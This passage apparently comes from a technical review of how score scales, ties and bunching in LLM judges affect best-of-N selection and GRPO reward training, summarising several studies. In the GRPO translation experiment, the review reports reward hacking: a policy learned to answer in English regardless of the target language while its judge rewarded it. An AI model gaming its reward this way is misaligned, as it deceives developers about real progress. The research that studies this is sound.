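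A preference for round numbers doesn't explain everything, since the most common score on the 3.7–4.7 scale was 4.6, which is no rounder than 4.7. The 59.2% for that scale is also uncertain. A 4.6 rescales to exactly 90, so when the other score is 100, the difference is exactly the 10-point threshold, and floating-point rounding errors could decide whether it counts.

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One lists the permitted scores: 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other explains the ends of the scale, telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. For the range 6.2–7.2, these are the percentages of scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result:

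| Benchmark | Original prompt | Permitted scores listed | Ends explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7 | 81.1 | 28.6 |
| IFEval | 92.9 | 83.4 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1 | 93.7 | 71.6 |

Explaining the ends of the scale worked better, especially in mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. On Arena-Hard, the judge still gave the maximum score to only 24.2% of answers, perhaps because few replies to an open-ended request are perfect. The explanation makes the scales agree by moving more answers to the top, but it doesn't help separate good answers from each other.

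### Other judges and other models' answers

The researchers also compared a 0–5 scale with a 0.74–1.48 scale for 17 judges, using two benchmarks with known answers. The share of scores that changed by more than 10 points between the two scales was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were often steadier. For GPT-OSS, the share fell from 51.1% at 20 billion parameters to 16.7% at 120 billion. But it was still 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3 was steadier at 8 billion parameters than at 32 billion.

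A judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones quite well and still be sensitive to the scale. Gemma-3-4B scored a correct answer above a wrong one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, yet 88.0% of its scores moved when the scale changed. The prompt's language also matters. When GPT-5-mini's instructions were in Korean instead of English, the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

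The ranking of whole models was much more stable. GPT-5-mini scored answers from eight models on six scales, and the models ranked in the same order on every scale, on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. But each model's score is an average over 500 answers, and the models differ widely in strength. Best-of-N selection and GRPO depend on the order of a few similar responses to one prompt, which this comparison doesn't test.

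### Agreement with people on three scales

Stable scores can still be wrong, so it helps to compare them with human ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

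The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the judge scores everything two points too high. The table compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
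| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat responses (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and in four of the six tasks. But the 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is small, and with only 25 items per task, the results for individual tasks could easily change if the study were repeated. On chat responses, the task closest to what a reward model does, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale.

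The poor overall result for 0–10 may come partly from the human raters. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the six women agreed with each other almost equally on 0–10 and 0–5. The men's agreement with the models also fell further than the women's.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give a 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. Their experiment compares ranges of numbers, so it doesn't show that the six whole numbers from 0 to 5 are enough.

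After rescaling, each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chat responses, where Mistral-7B's agreement was 0.48. The scale may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because the models sampled their scores at a temperature of 1, which would produce some variation even on a single scale.

### Moving a five-point scale up and down

In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had open models score the coherence of news summaries that people had already rated. The judge always had five integers to choose from, but the range was 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Adding the same constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a judge that moved its scores up with the scale would correlate equally well with the human ratings on all four.

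The judge models' agreement with human ratings depended on the score range, an effect Fujinuma calls score range bias. The rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.257 on the 2–6 scale to 0.426 on 3–7. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 0.313 on 2–6 to 0.468 on 1–5. On the 2–6 scale, Llama gave mostly 4s, while a smaller Qwen model gave mostly 2s. On the 3–7 scale, Qwen2.5-14B sometimes gave scores below the minimum of 3.

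Models from the same family tended to favour the same numbers, and Fujinuma used this to correct the bias. The method, contrastive decoding, has four steps:

1. The judge and a much smaller model from its family read the same prompt.
2. Each model computes a probability for every score it might print.
3. Software subtracts part of the smaller model's log-probability from the judge's: value of score s = log P_judge(s) − λ × log P_small(s).
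4. The score with the highest value becomes the output.

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 50% to a 4 and 35% to a 5, while the small model assigns them 70% and 10%. With λ at 0.5, the 4 gets a value of −0.51 and the 5 gets 0.10, so the output changes from 4 to 5. With λ at 0.1, the output would stay at 4. Asato and colleagues' correction has the same form but uses a model's random-number preferences instead of the small model's probabilities.

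The ideal helper shares the judge's bias but knows little about quality. Llama-3.2-1B fits this description, since its own scores had almost no correlation with the human ones. A better helper cancels good judgement along with the bias. When Fujinuma replaced Qwen2.5-3B with the 7-billion-parameter version as the helper, the 14-billion-parameter judge's correlation on 1–5 fell from 0.470 to 0.282. With the small helpers, the correlations were:

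| Range | Llama-3.1-8B alone | With 1B helper | Qwen2.5-14B alone | With 3B helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Most of the improvement came on ranges where the judge had done badly. The method needs human ratings to tune λ, which Fujinuma did separately for each range on a tenth of the articles. When Qwen2.5-7B scored the relevance of summaries on a 2–6 scale, however, the correction reduced its correlation with human ratings from 0.398 to 0.134.

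### How many points a rater can use

Survey researchers have argued for decades about how many options a rating scale should have. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a review by Cox. According to the review, more options let people record finer differences, but options that they can't use consistently only add random error. Cox concluded that two or three options are too few and that more than nine bring no benefit.

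Newer evidence is more favorable to long scales. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave 3,434 Taiwanese students a questionnaire about career interests, with answer formats ranging from five options to a continuous line. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, rose quickly up to seven or eight options and more slowly after that. For one group of interests, it was 0.626 with five options, 0.729 with seven, 0.765 with nine and 0.835 with 101.

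High reliability does not guarantee accuracy. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, and these habits can make scores more consistent without making them more informative. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites evidence that these habits affect longer scales more.

A questionnaire combines many items, while a reward model often gives a single score. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, replacing a three-option scale with a continuous one raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 for an 11-item questionnaire, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 for a 61-item one. A single score should therefore benefit more from a finer scale, provided the judge can use the extra points.

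It is unclear whether finer scales make model judges more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. After converting the scores to a 1–7 scale, they found an average error of 0.44 points for the finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 for the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3). But each human score was an average over at least ten people, so it usually fell between two whole numbers. Even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would miss such averages by about a quarter of a point, which could explain much of the difference.

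Wang, Zhang and Choi likewise found that a 99-point scale did not reliably reduce ties. More points let a judge report finer distinctions, but none of these experiments shows that they improve its ability to detect differences between responses.

Developers also want several judges to agree. For *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about chatbots' long-term memories, researchers had three judges score 30 samples. All three gave the same score 40.0% of the time on a five-point scale and 34.5% on a six-point scale. This is weak evidence for the five-point scale, because the difference is only about two samples and exact agreement is harder with more options.

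### What labels add

The developers of the Salamandra language models wrote a verbal label, or anchor, for every point on their judges' scales so that they could interpret the scores. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), they could not always find five distinct levels. For some criteria, even human experts had trouble choosing between neighbouring descriptions, so the developers used a two-point scale instead. *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* notes a similar problem in survey design, where suitable adjectives for seven labelled points are hard to find. A 100-point scale can have labels at only a few points, so the judge must work out what the other scores mean.

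The numbers on a scale can carry meanings that conflict with the intended ones. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts on 16 scales. When the toxicity scale ran from −5 to 5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. A harmless comment with a score of 0 then counts as moderately toxic after rescaling. Jo and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment in which people made a related mistake, choosing the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same.

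Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that a scale from −3 to 3 inflated toxicity scores by an average of 0.31 points on the 1–7 scale. Prompts that described every value reduced the inflation, but they also contained more examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the descriptions may not explain the whole reduction.

Jo and colleagues added a rubric that broke each quality into several dimensions, but the scores stayed just as sensitive to the scale. Such a rubric lists what the judge should look for but doesn't define how much toxicity makes a 3, so it can't replace anchors, which describe what particular scores mean. Anchors didn't remove the sensitivity either, since every prompt in the study defined the bottom, middle and top of the scale, and changing one feature of the scale still moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range.

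### Why rescaling does not make scores comparable

The rescaling formula treats a score as a position between the two ends of the scale. It works only if the judge puts each response at the same relative position on every scale. It fails, for example, if the judge stops at 7.0 when the maximum is 7.2, or uses 0 to mean "none" on a scale from −5 to 5.

Changing the scale shifts scores by an amount that depends on the response, so subtracting a constant would not correct them. When Kim and colleagues changed the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 on Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini's answers lost 7.2 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B's lost 12.3. Unlike a constant shift, an uneven one would also change the advantages in GRPO.

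Fixed cut-offs are especially risky. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above 80 out of 100. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the equivalent cut-off is 7.0, so the rule would reject every response that scored 7.0, the score GPT-5-mini gave most often. A developer who changes the scale needs to score a sample of responses on both scales and reset the cut-off.

Changing the scale can have little effect on average scores if the scales are ordinary ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, excluding the scale from −3 to 3, changing the scale moved a judge's average toxicity bias by only 0.07 points on the 1–7 scale. Rises and falls can cancel out in that average because it covers more than 500 sentences, but a change in a reward model's score for a single response isn't offset this way.

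## What tied and bunched scores do to selection and training

In GRPO, a response's score counts only in relation to the other scores in its group. Four sets of scores for four responses show how bunching changes the training signal:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

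When all four responses get an 8, the standard deviation is zero. Training software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, even though the policy has written four responses and the judge four critiques. That is the right result if the responses are equally good, but if one was better, the policy isn't trained to prefer it.

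If three responses score 8 and one scores 9, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the response with the 9 gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the best response gets in the group scored 2, 4, 6 and 8. The advantage is the same whether the 9 reflects real quality or just a slightly more favorable critique. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10 would produce the same advantages. In a group of G responses, one score above G − 1 equal ones always gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 responses and 7.94 for 64.

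Suppose four responses are equally good, and the judge has a 90% chance of giving each an 8 and a 10% chance of giving it a 9. About a third of such groups will contain both scores and produce an update that has nothing to do with quality. This random noise mostly cancels out over many prompts, so it slows learning more than it misdirects it. But if the stray 9s go slightly more often to longer responses, that bias won't cancel out, and the updates will keep favouring length.

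The last two rows of the table have identical advantages, although one set of scores covers six points and the other only 0.3. Narrow scores are therefore harmless if the small differences between them are real. Bunching does harm through ties and amplified noise. If each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of half a point, neighbours 0.1 apart will swap places 44% of the time, compared with 0.2% for neighbours two points apart.

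This holds for the original GRPO formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits that division, so a narrow range of scores also weakens the updates. A developer can offset that by multiplying every score by the same constant, but tied scores will stay tied.

### A judge that gives everyone full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove what happens when a judge gives every response in a group the same score. Their policy writes only the reasoning for a problem, and a second model with frozen weights turns it into an answer, which a program checks. Half the reward comes from that check. The other half is the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate. If the judge always gives the score c, the expected reward for a piece of reasoning R is

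0.5 × (1 + c) × P(success with R) − 0.5 × c × P(success without reasoning)

The last term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 0.5 × (1 + c). This leaves the ranking that the program's check would have given without a judge.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grading with a written rubric, came close to this extreme, giving the top score to 573 of 600 samples. A policy trained with its scores solved 51.5% of the programming problems in four test sets, about the same as the 52.3% from training on the program's check alone. Han and colleagues also trained a reward model, which writes no text, to tell good reasoning from slightly damaged versions of it. A policy trained with that model's scores solved 54.9%.

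### Choosing the best of four

In best-of-N selection, a tie for the top score means picking at random among the tied responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the resulting loss on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), each with four responses. Three came from the same Llama model, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score for each.

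GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 values on the scale. When it scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, it gave both the same score 67% of the time, while the reference scores tied 16% of the time. At least two responses shared the top score in 99% of cases, so GPT-5's scores could rule out weak responses but almost never identified a single best one. Selecting responses by these scores achieved 21% of the possible gain, where 0% is a random choice and 100% is always finding the best response.

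The usual check, correlation with the reference scores across all prompts and responses, would not have revealed this. GPT-5's overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but within a prompt it was only 0.27. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge that gives the first group higher scores will agree with the reference overall, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

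An extreme invented case makes the point:

| Prompt | Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 8 | 9 |
| Easy | B | 9 | 8 |
| Hard | C | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | D | 3 | 2 |

The correlation over all four responses is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse response for both prompts. GRPO would also favor the worse responses, because subtracting each group's mean score removes the difference between prompts, which is all the judge got right.

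Landesberg also had five judges score the responses to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge did worse within a prompt than overall, but GPT-5.2 did far better than the rest, so a weak signal within prompts isn't inevitable. The overall correlation also depends on the choice of test responses. It rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main experiment, although the judge's ability to separate the four similar ones didn't change.

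#### What direct comparison recovered

GPT-5 might have given equal scores because it saw no difference between the responses, or because it saw a difference that the scores didn't show. To find out, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and asked GPT-5 which response was better, allowing it to call a tie. Ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 had scored 3,662 of the pairs equally although the reference preferred one response. It now named a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally.

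Comparing every pair of responses did less well than scoring each one separately when the task was to pick the best of four. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12% with comparisons, and GPT-5 achieved 80% and 69%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from its 21% in the main experiment that the small samples, or some difference in the set-up, must have had a large effect. Comparisons did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, achieving 51% against 21% for scores, but nearly all of those prompts lacked some of the six comparisons.

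Averaging five scores for each response reduced ties at the top from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The judge still chose correctly 51.0% of the time when it scored each response once and rescored only the top two if they were less than ten points apart, which took 7.7 judgements per prompt instead of 20.

### Translations judged alone and in groups

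Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found the same problem in machine translation and followed it into GRPO training. They counted how often two judges gave a translation the maximum score, first when the judge saw each translation alone and then when it saw up to four translations of the same text together. The ranges cover seven test sets:

| Judge | Maximum score, alone | Maximum score, in a group |
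|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

The rates of full marks in groups are less worrying than they look, even for Gemini. A judge that gave full marks to exactly one translation in every group of two to four would have a rate between 25% and 50%, with no ties at the top.

Seeing the alternatives also made the judges more accurate. One test set paired an expert's translation of difficult text, full of idioms and slang, with a weaker model's attempt. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the expert's version higher in 47% of pairs when it scored the two translations separately and in 82% when it saw them together. The measure counts a tie as an error, so an unknown part of the improvement comes from breaking ties. The rest would come from catching errors that are easy to miss in a fluent translation without a correct one for comparison.

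Large judges are too slow for this work during training, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter one, the Group Relative Reward Model or GRRM. It reads up to four translations, compares them in writing, states a ranking and then gives each a score. Its own training reward has two parts:

reward = share of pairs in the right order + average credit for the gaps between scores

A gap between scores earns a credit of 1 if it matches the gap in the reference scores, 0.6 if it is off by one point, 0.2 if it is off by two, and 0 if it is off by more. If the scores contradict the stated ranking, the whole reward is zero. DeepSeek-GRM's rule depends only on the order of the scores.

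The size of the gaps probably matters here. Yang and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation when they trained GRRM, and they seem not to have done so for the translation policy either. They shrank the policy's rewards to between 0 and 0.1 to make the updates smaller, and dividing by the standard deviation would have cancelled that effect.

They then trained the same translation model with several rewards, using four translations per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results out of 100. The first two columns cover the difficult texts, and the last averages scores over ordinary texts in seven languages.

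| Reward model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 80.8 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Scalar | 85.6 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Generative, one translation at a time | 84.3 | 46.4 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 87.3 | 84.4 | 83.9 |

The reward from the judge that scored translations one at a time climbed quickly to near its ceiling and stayed there, while GRRM's rose slowly. The policy trained with that judge learned to answer in English whatever the target language, and the judge rewarded it for doing so. The scalar model made a milder version of the same mistake, although its scores have no maximum to bunch up at. The policy's collapse to 8.2 is therefore a case of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues argue that saturation left the policy with little to learn from, but that can't fully explain the collapse, because a policy that gets no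 signal should stay where it started. All three reward models were trained only on Chinese and English data, which may have left room for the reward hacking.

Translation into English gives a better idea of how much harm saturation does, because a policy can't get undeserved reward there by answering in English. GRRM led the judge that scores responses one at a time by 3 points on difficult texts and by less than 1 on ordinary ones.

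### Training a judge to avoid ties

A judge can also learn to give different scores to responses it reads separately. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a judge to do this with 22,000 pairs of responses and no human scores. The researchers made the worse response in each pair artificially, for example by having a model answer a distorted version of the prompt. The judge reads one response at a time, reasons about it and scores it from 0 to 10. Both judgements in a pair earn a reward of 1 if the better response has the higher score, and 0 if it has a lower or equal score.

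This training reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ties from 25% to 9% of pairs on PPE Correctness, and from 27% to 8% on JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges on the same data to compare two responses directly. Those judges rarely produce ties, but they have position bias, so swapping the two responses often changed their verdict.

They suggest that the pointwise judge is better because it is more often right regardless of the order of the responses. At 8 billion parameters, it was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on only 39.1%. But this measure gives no credit for a tie or for a verdict that is right in only one order. The next table, in percentages, gives half credit for both by averaging the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counting a tie as half right.

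| Size and test set | Pairwise: verdict changed with order | Pointwise: ties | Pairwise accuracy | Pointwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, PPE Correctness | 36.8 | 9.4 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| 8 billion, JudgeBench | 27.7 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| 70 billion, PPE Correctness | 21.9 | 13.7 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| 70 billion, JudgeBench | 20.6 | 16.6 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

Neither numeric scoring nor pairwise comparison is clearly better at handling two responses of nearly equal quality. Numeric scoring tends to produce a tie, while pairwise comparison tends to produce a verdict that depends on the order of the responses. For GRPO, a tie is safer because it gives neither response an edge over the other, whereas an arbitrary verdict makes the model more likely to produce one of them for no good reason.

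Scores can still bunch when a judge reads two responses together. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that reads both responses and scores each one. Its scores clustered around fewer values than the pointwise judge's, although the gap between the better and worse responses' scores was larger.

#### IRPM: one group of scores against another

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses several scores per response to make the training signal steadier. The judge scores the preferred and rejected responses separately, four times each, and writes a new critique each time. A judgement of the preferred response receives +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. For judgements of the rejected response, the rule is reversed.

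Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 8 and 6, and the rejected one gets 6, 7, 5 and 6. The averages are 7.25 and 6. All four judgements of the rejected response get a reward of +1, since even the highest score, 7, is below 7.25. Among the judgements of the preferred response, the 6 gets −1 because it equals the rejected response's average instead of exceeding it. GRPO then makes the critique that led to the 6 less likely. If people had rated the preferred response "much better", a score would have to be on the correct side of the other response's average by more than a point to get +1.

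Song and colleagues trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 pairs, leaving out those where people only slightly preferred one response. Their 32-billion-parameter judge still gave tied scores on 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two votes per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% with two votes and 81.4% with eight.

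They name ties as one main reason why voting helps so much. The benchmarks seem to count ties as errors, since an untrained Llama model scores well below 50% on choices between two responses. If so, eight votes turned 7.7 points of ties into at most 4.2 points of correct answers, which means that at most about 55% of the broken ties went the right way, only slightly better than chance. Fewer ties on a benchmark therefore don't necessarily mean that the judge distinguishes quality much better.

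One variant of the training reward replaced the fixed +1 or −1 with an amount that grew with the distance between the two responses' scores. The scores drifted towards the ends of the scale, and training collapsed. Once every judgement has the order right, their rewards differ only because of the size of the score gap. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages, which trains the judge to exaggerate the gap.

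### Replacing scores with ranks

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should not ask generative reward models for scores. They trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at choosing between two responses, but policies trained with the two models were about equally good.

The generative model compared each new response with one that the policy had written by greedy decoding. The reward was the probability of the token naming the new response as the winner. Wang and colleagues say that this probability often collapses after the model writes out its reasoning, much as Wang, Zhang and Choi found for scores. That would leave the reward close to 0 or 1 for every response.

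The training results support this explanation only weakly. If the collapse were the main problem, removing the judge's reasoning should have helped a good deal. Instead, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 31.4% to 32.4% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and fell from 35.8% to 35.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. However, removing the reasoning probably also makes the judge worse, which could cancel part of the benefit.

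Wang and colleagues discard the probabilities and count wins. In one version, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another:

reward = α × number of other responses beaten, where α is a fixed multiplier

Such verdicts can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The judge therefore compares each pair several times, and software looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. In the other version, the judge compares each response with a set of anchor responses that a reference model wrote in advance, and the reward depends on how many anchors the response beats.

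With the 8-billion-parameter judge, and a policy that reasons before answering, the results in per cent were:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of winning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

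Counting wins worked better than using probabilities on all three benchmarks, and the pattern was similar with the smaller judge. But each response took part in several comparisons instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The experiment is good evidence against using token probabilities as a reward after reasoning. It doesn't show whether ranks are better than written scores, because it included no judge that writes a score for each response, with or without voting.

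### What ranking costs

Ranks remove ties by spacing the responses evenly. If four responses win three, two, one and no comparisons, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2. The advantages are the same whether the best response is excellent and the worst useless, or all four are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues say that the number of wins reflects how much better one response is than another, but this is true only when the judge's verdicts vary on close pairs and its votes count separately. With one final verdict per pair, a narrow win counts as much as an easy one. NVIDIA's tie-break for Nemotron 3 has a similar fault, since it puts at least a point between two responses that the judge scored equally.

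The number of judgements grows quickly too. For a group of 16 responses, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Judgements per prompt |
|---|---|
| A separate score for each response | 16 |
| Separate scores, eight votes each | 128 |
| Each response against four others | 64 |
| Every pair, in one order | 120 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 240 |
| Each response against eight anchors | 128 |

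Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but eight anchors save none in a group of 16 responses, only in larger groups. A single comparison also takes more compute than a single score, because the judge reads two responses and writes more about them. Meta's pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning, and its pointwise judge at 300 to 400.

Pairwise judging also suffers from position bias. Even the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge changed its verdict on a fifth of pairs when the responses were swapped. Judging every pair in both orders exposes these cases but doubles the compute. Training can reduce the bias but hasn't removed it. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the 8-billion-parameter judge only for being right in both orders, the share of changed verdicts on PPE Correctness fell from 36.8% to 28.7%.

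GRRM avoids most of this by ranking the whole group in one judgement. It trained on groups of at most four translations, so it may rank larger groups less accurately. But using only four responses per prompt gives a lone winner a smaller advantage than it would get in a group of 16.

Scoring responses separately, with several votes each, may work as well as comparing them for the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues trained a policy with IRPM and with two judges that compare responses, RRM and RM-R1. For a group of eight responses, RRM needed 32 comparisons per prompt and IRPM needed 8 scores. Training with IRPM raised the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than training with RRM did. With four votes per response, IRPM used about as much computation as the comparing judges, and the policy reached 56.6%, also higher than with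 RM-R1. However, IRPM had a newer base model. In a fairer test on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, with the same base model and data, a judge that compares responses averaged 77.7%, IRPM 77.1% and a scalar model 71.6%.

Comparisons therefore seem most useful when a general model gives nearly every response the same score, as GPT-5 did on Chatbot Arena prompts. They can recover less from a judge trained to avoid ties, because its scores leave out less information.

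Ranks also don't show how good responses are in absolute terms. The best of four terrible translations gets the same three wins as the best of four excellent ones, and Yang and colleagues list this as a weakness of GRRM. This doesn't affect GRPO itself, which ignores the absolute level anyway, but it limits what else developers can do with the reward. They can't use it to drop prompts on which every response is poor, or to keep only responses above a certain standard. They also can't track the policy's progress by its average reward, because the average number of wins in a group of four is always 1.5.

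Anchors restore some of this information, because a policy that improves will beat more of them. As with NVIDIA's fixed opponent, the risk is that the policy eventually beats them all and the ties come back.

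## One overall score or a list of criteria

A judge can also separate close responses by checking each one against several criteria, one at a time, instead of giving it a single rating. Software then adds up the results. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2025), compared training on such lists of criteria with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10.

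### Writing the criteria and combining them

Before training starts, a language model uses each question and a reference answer to write a separate list of criteria for that question. It is instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, though the published lists average 7.5. Each criterion is a sentence that a judge can check without outside knowledge, labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Applying the standard formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents are both essential, while explaining what one of the patient's test results means is optional.

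Gunjal and colleagues turned these lists into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and software calculates

reward = Σ weight × (1 if the response meets the criterion, otherwise 0) / Σ weight

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives the response one score from 1 to 10, so the judge determines how much each criterion counts.

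Suppose the list for the bread question has four criteria: the advice keeps the loaf good all week (weight 5), the reasons are correct (3), the steps are easy to follow (1) and the answer is brief (1). The answer with the wrong explanation about the fridge meets all but the second, so it gets 7/10, or 0.7. A judge without a list might give it 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.75 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

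Those two rewards are close, but other responses that meet three of the four criteria get different sums. A response that is only too long gets 0.9, and one whose only fault is that the bread goes stale gets 0.5. If the judge without a list gave all three responses a 4, the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. The weighted sums give them advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Adding up the criterion scores can also produce strange ties. A response with good advice but wrong reasons, muddled steps and too many words gets 0.5, the same as a brief, clear and well-reasoned response whose advice doesn't work. A judge giving one overall score can give the second response a 1 because its advice is useless.

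Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the list of criteria and gives a single overall score, beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms. The weighted sum did less well overall.

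Part of the gain comes from the reference answers behind the lists. In a further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, every judge gave a single score from 1 to 10, but each saw different material:

| What the judge saw besides the response | Policy's HealthBench score (%) |
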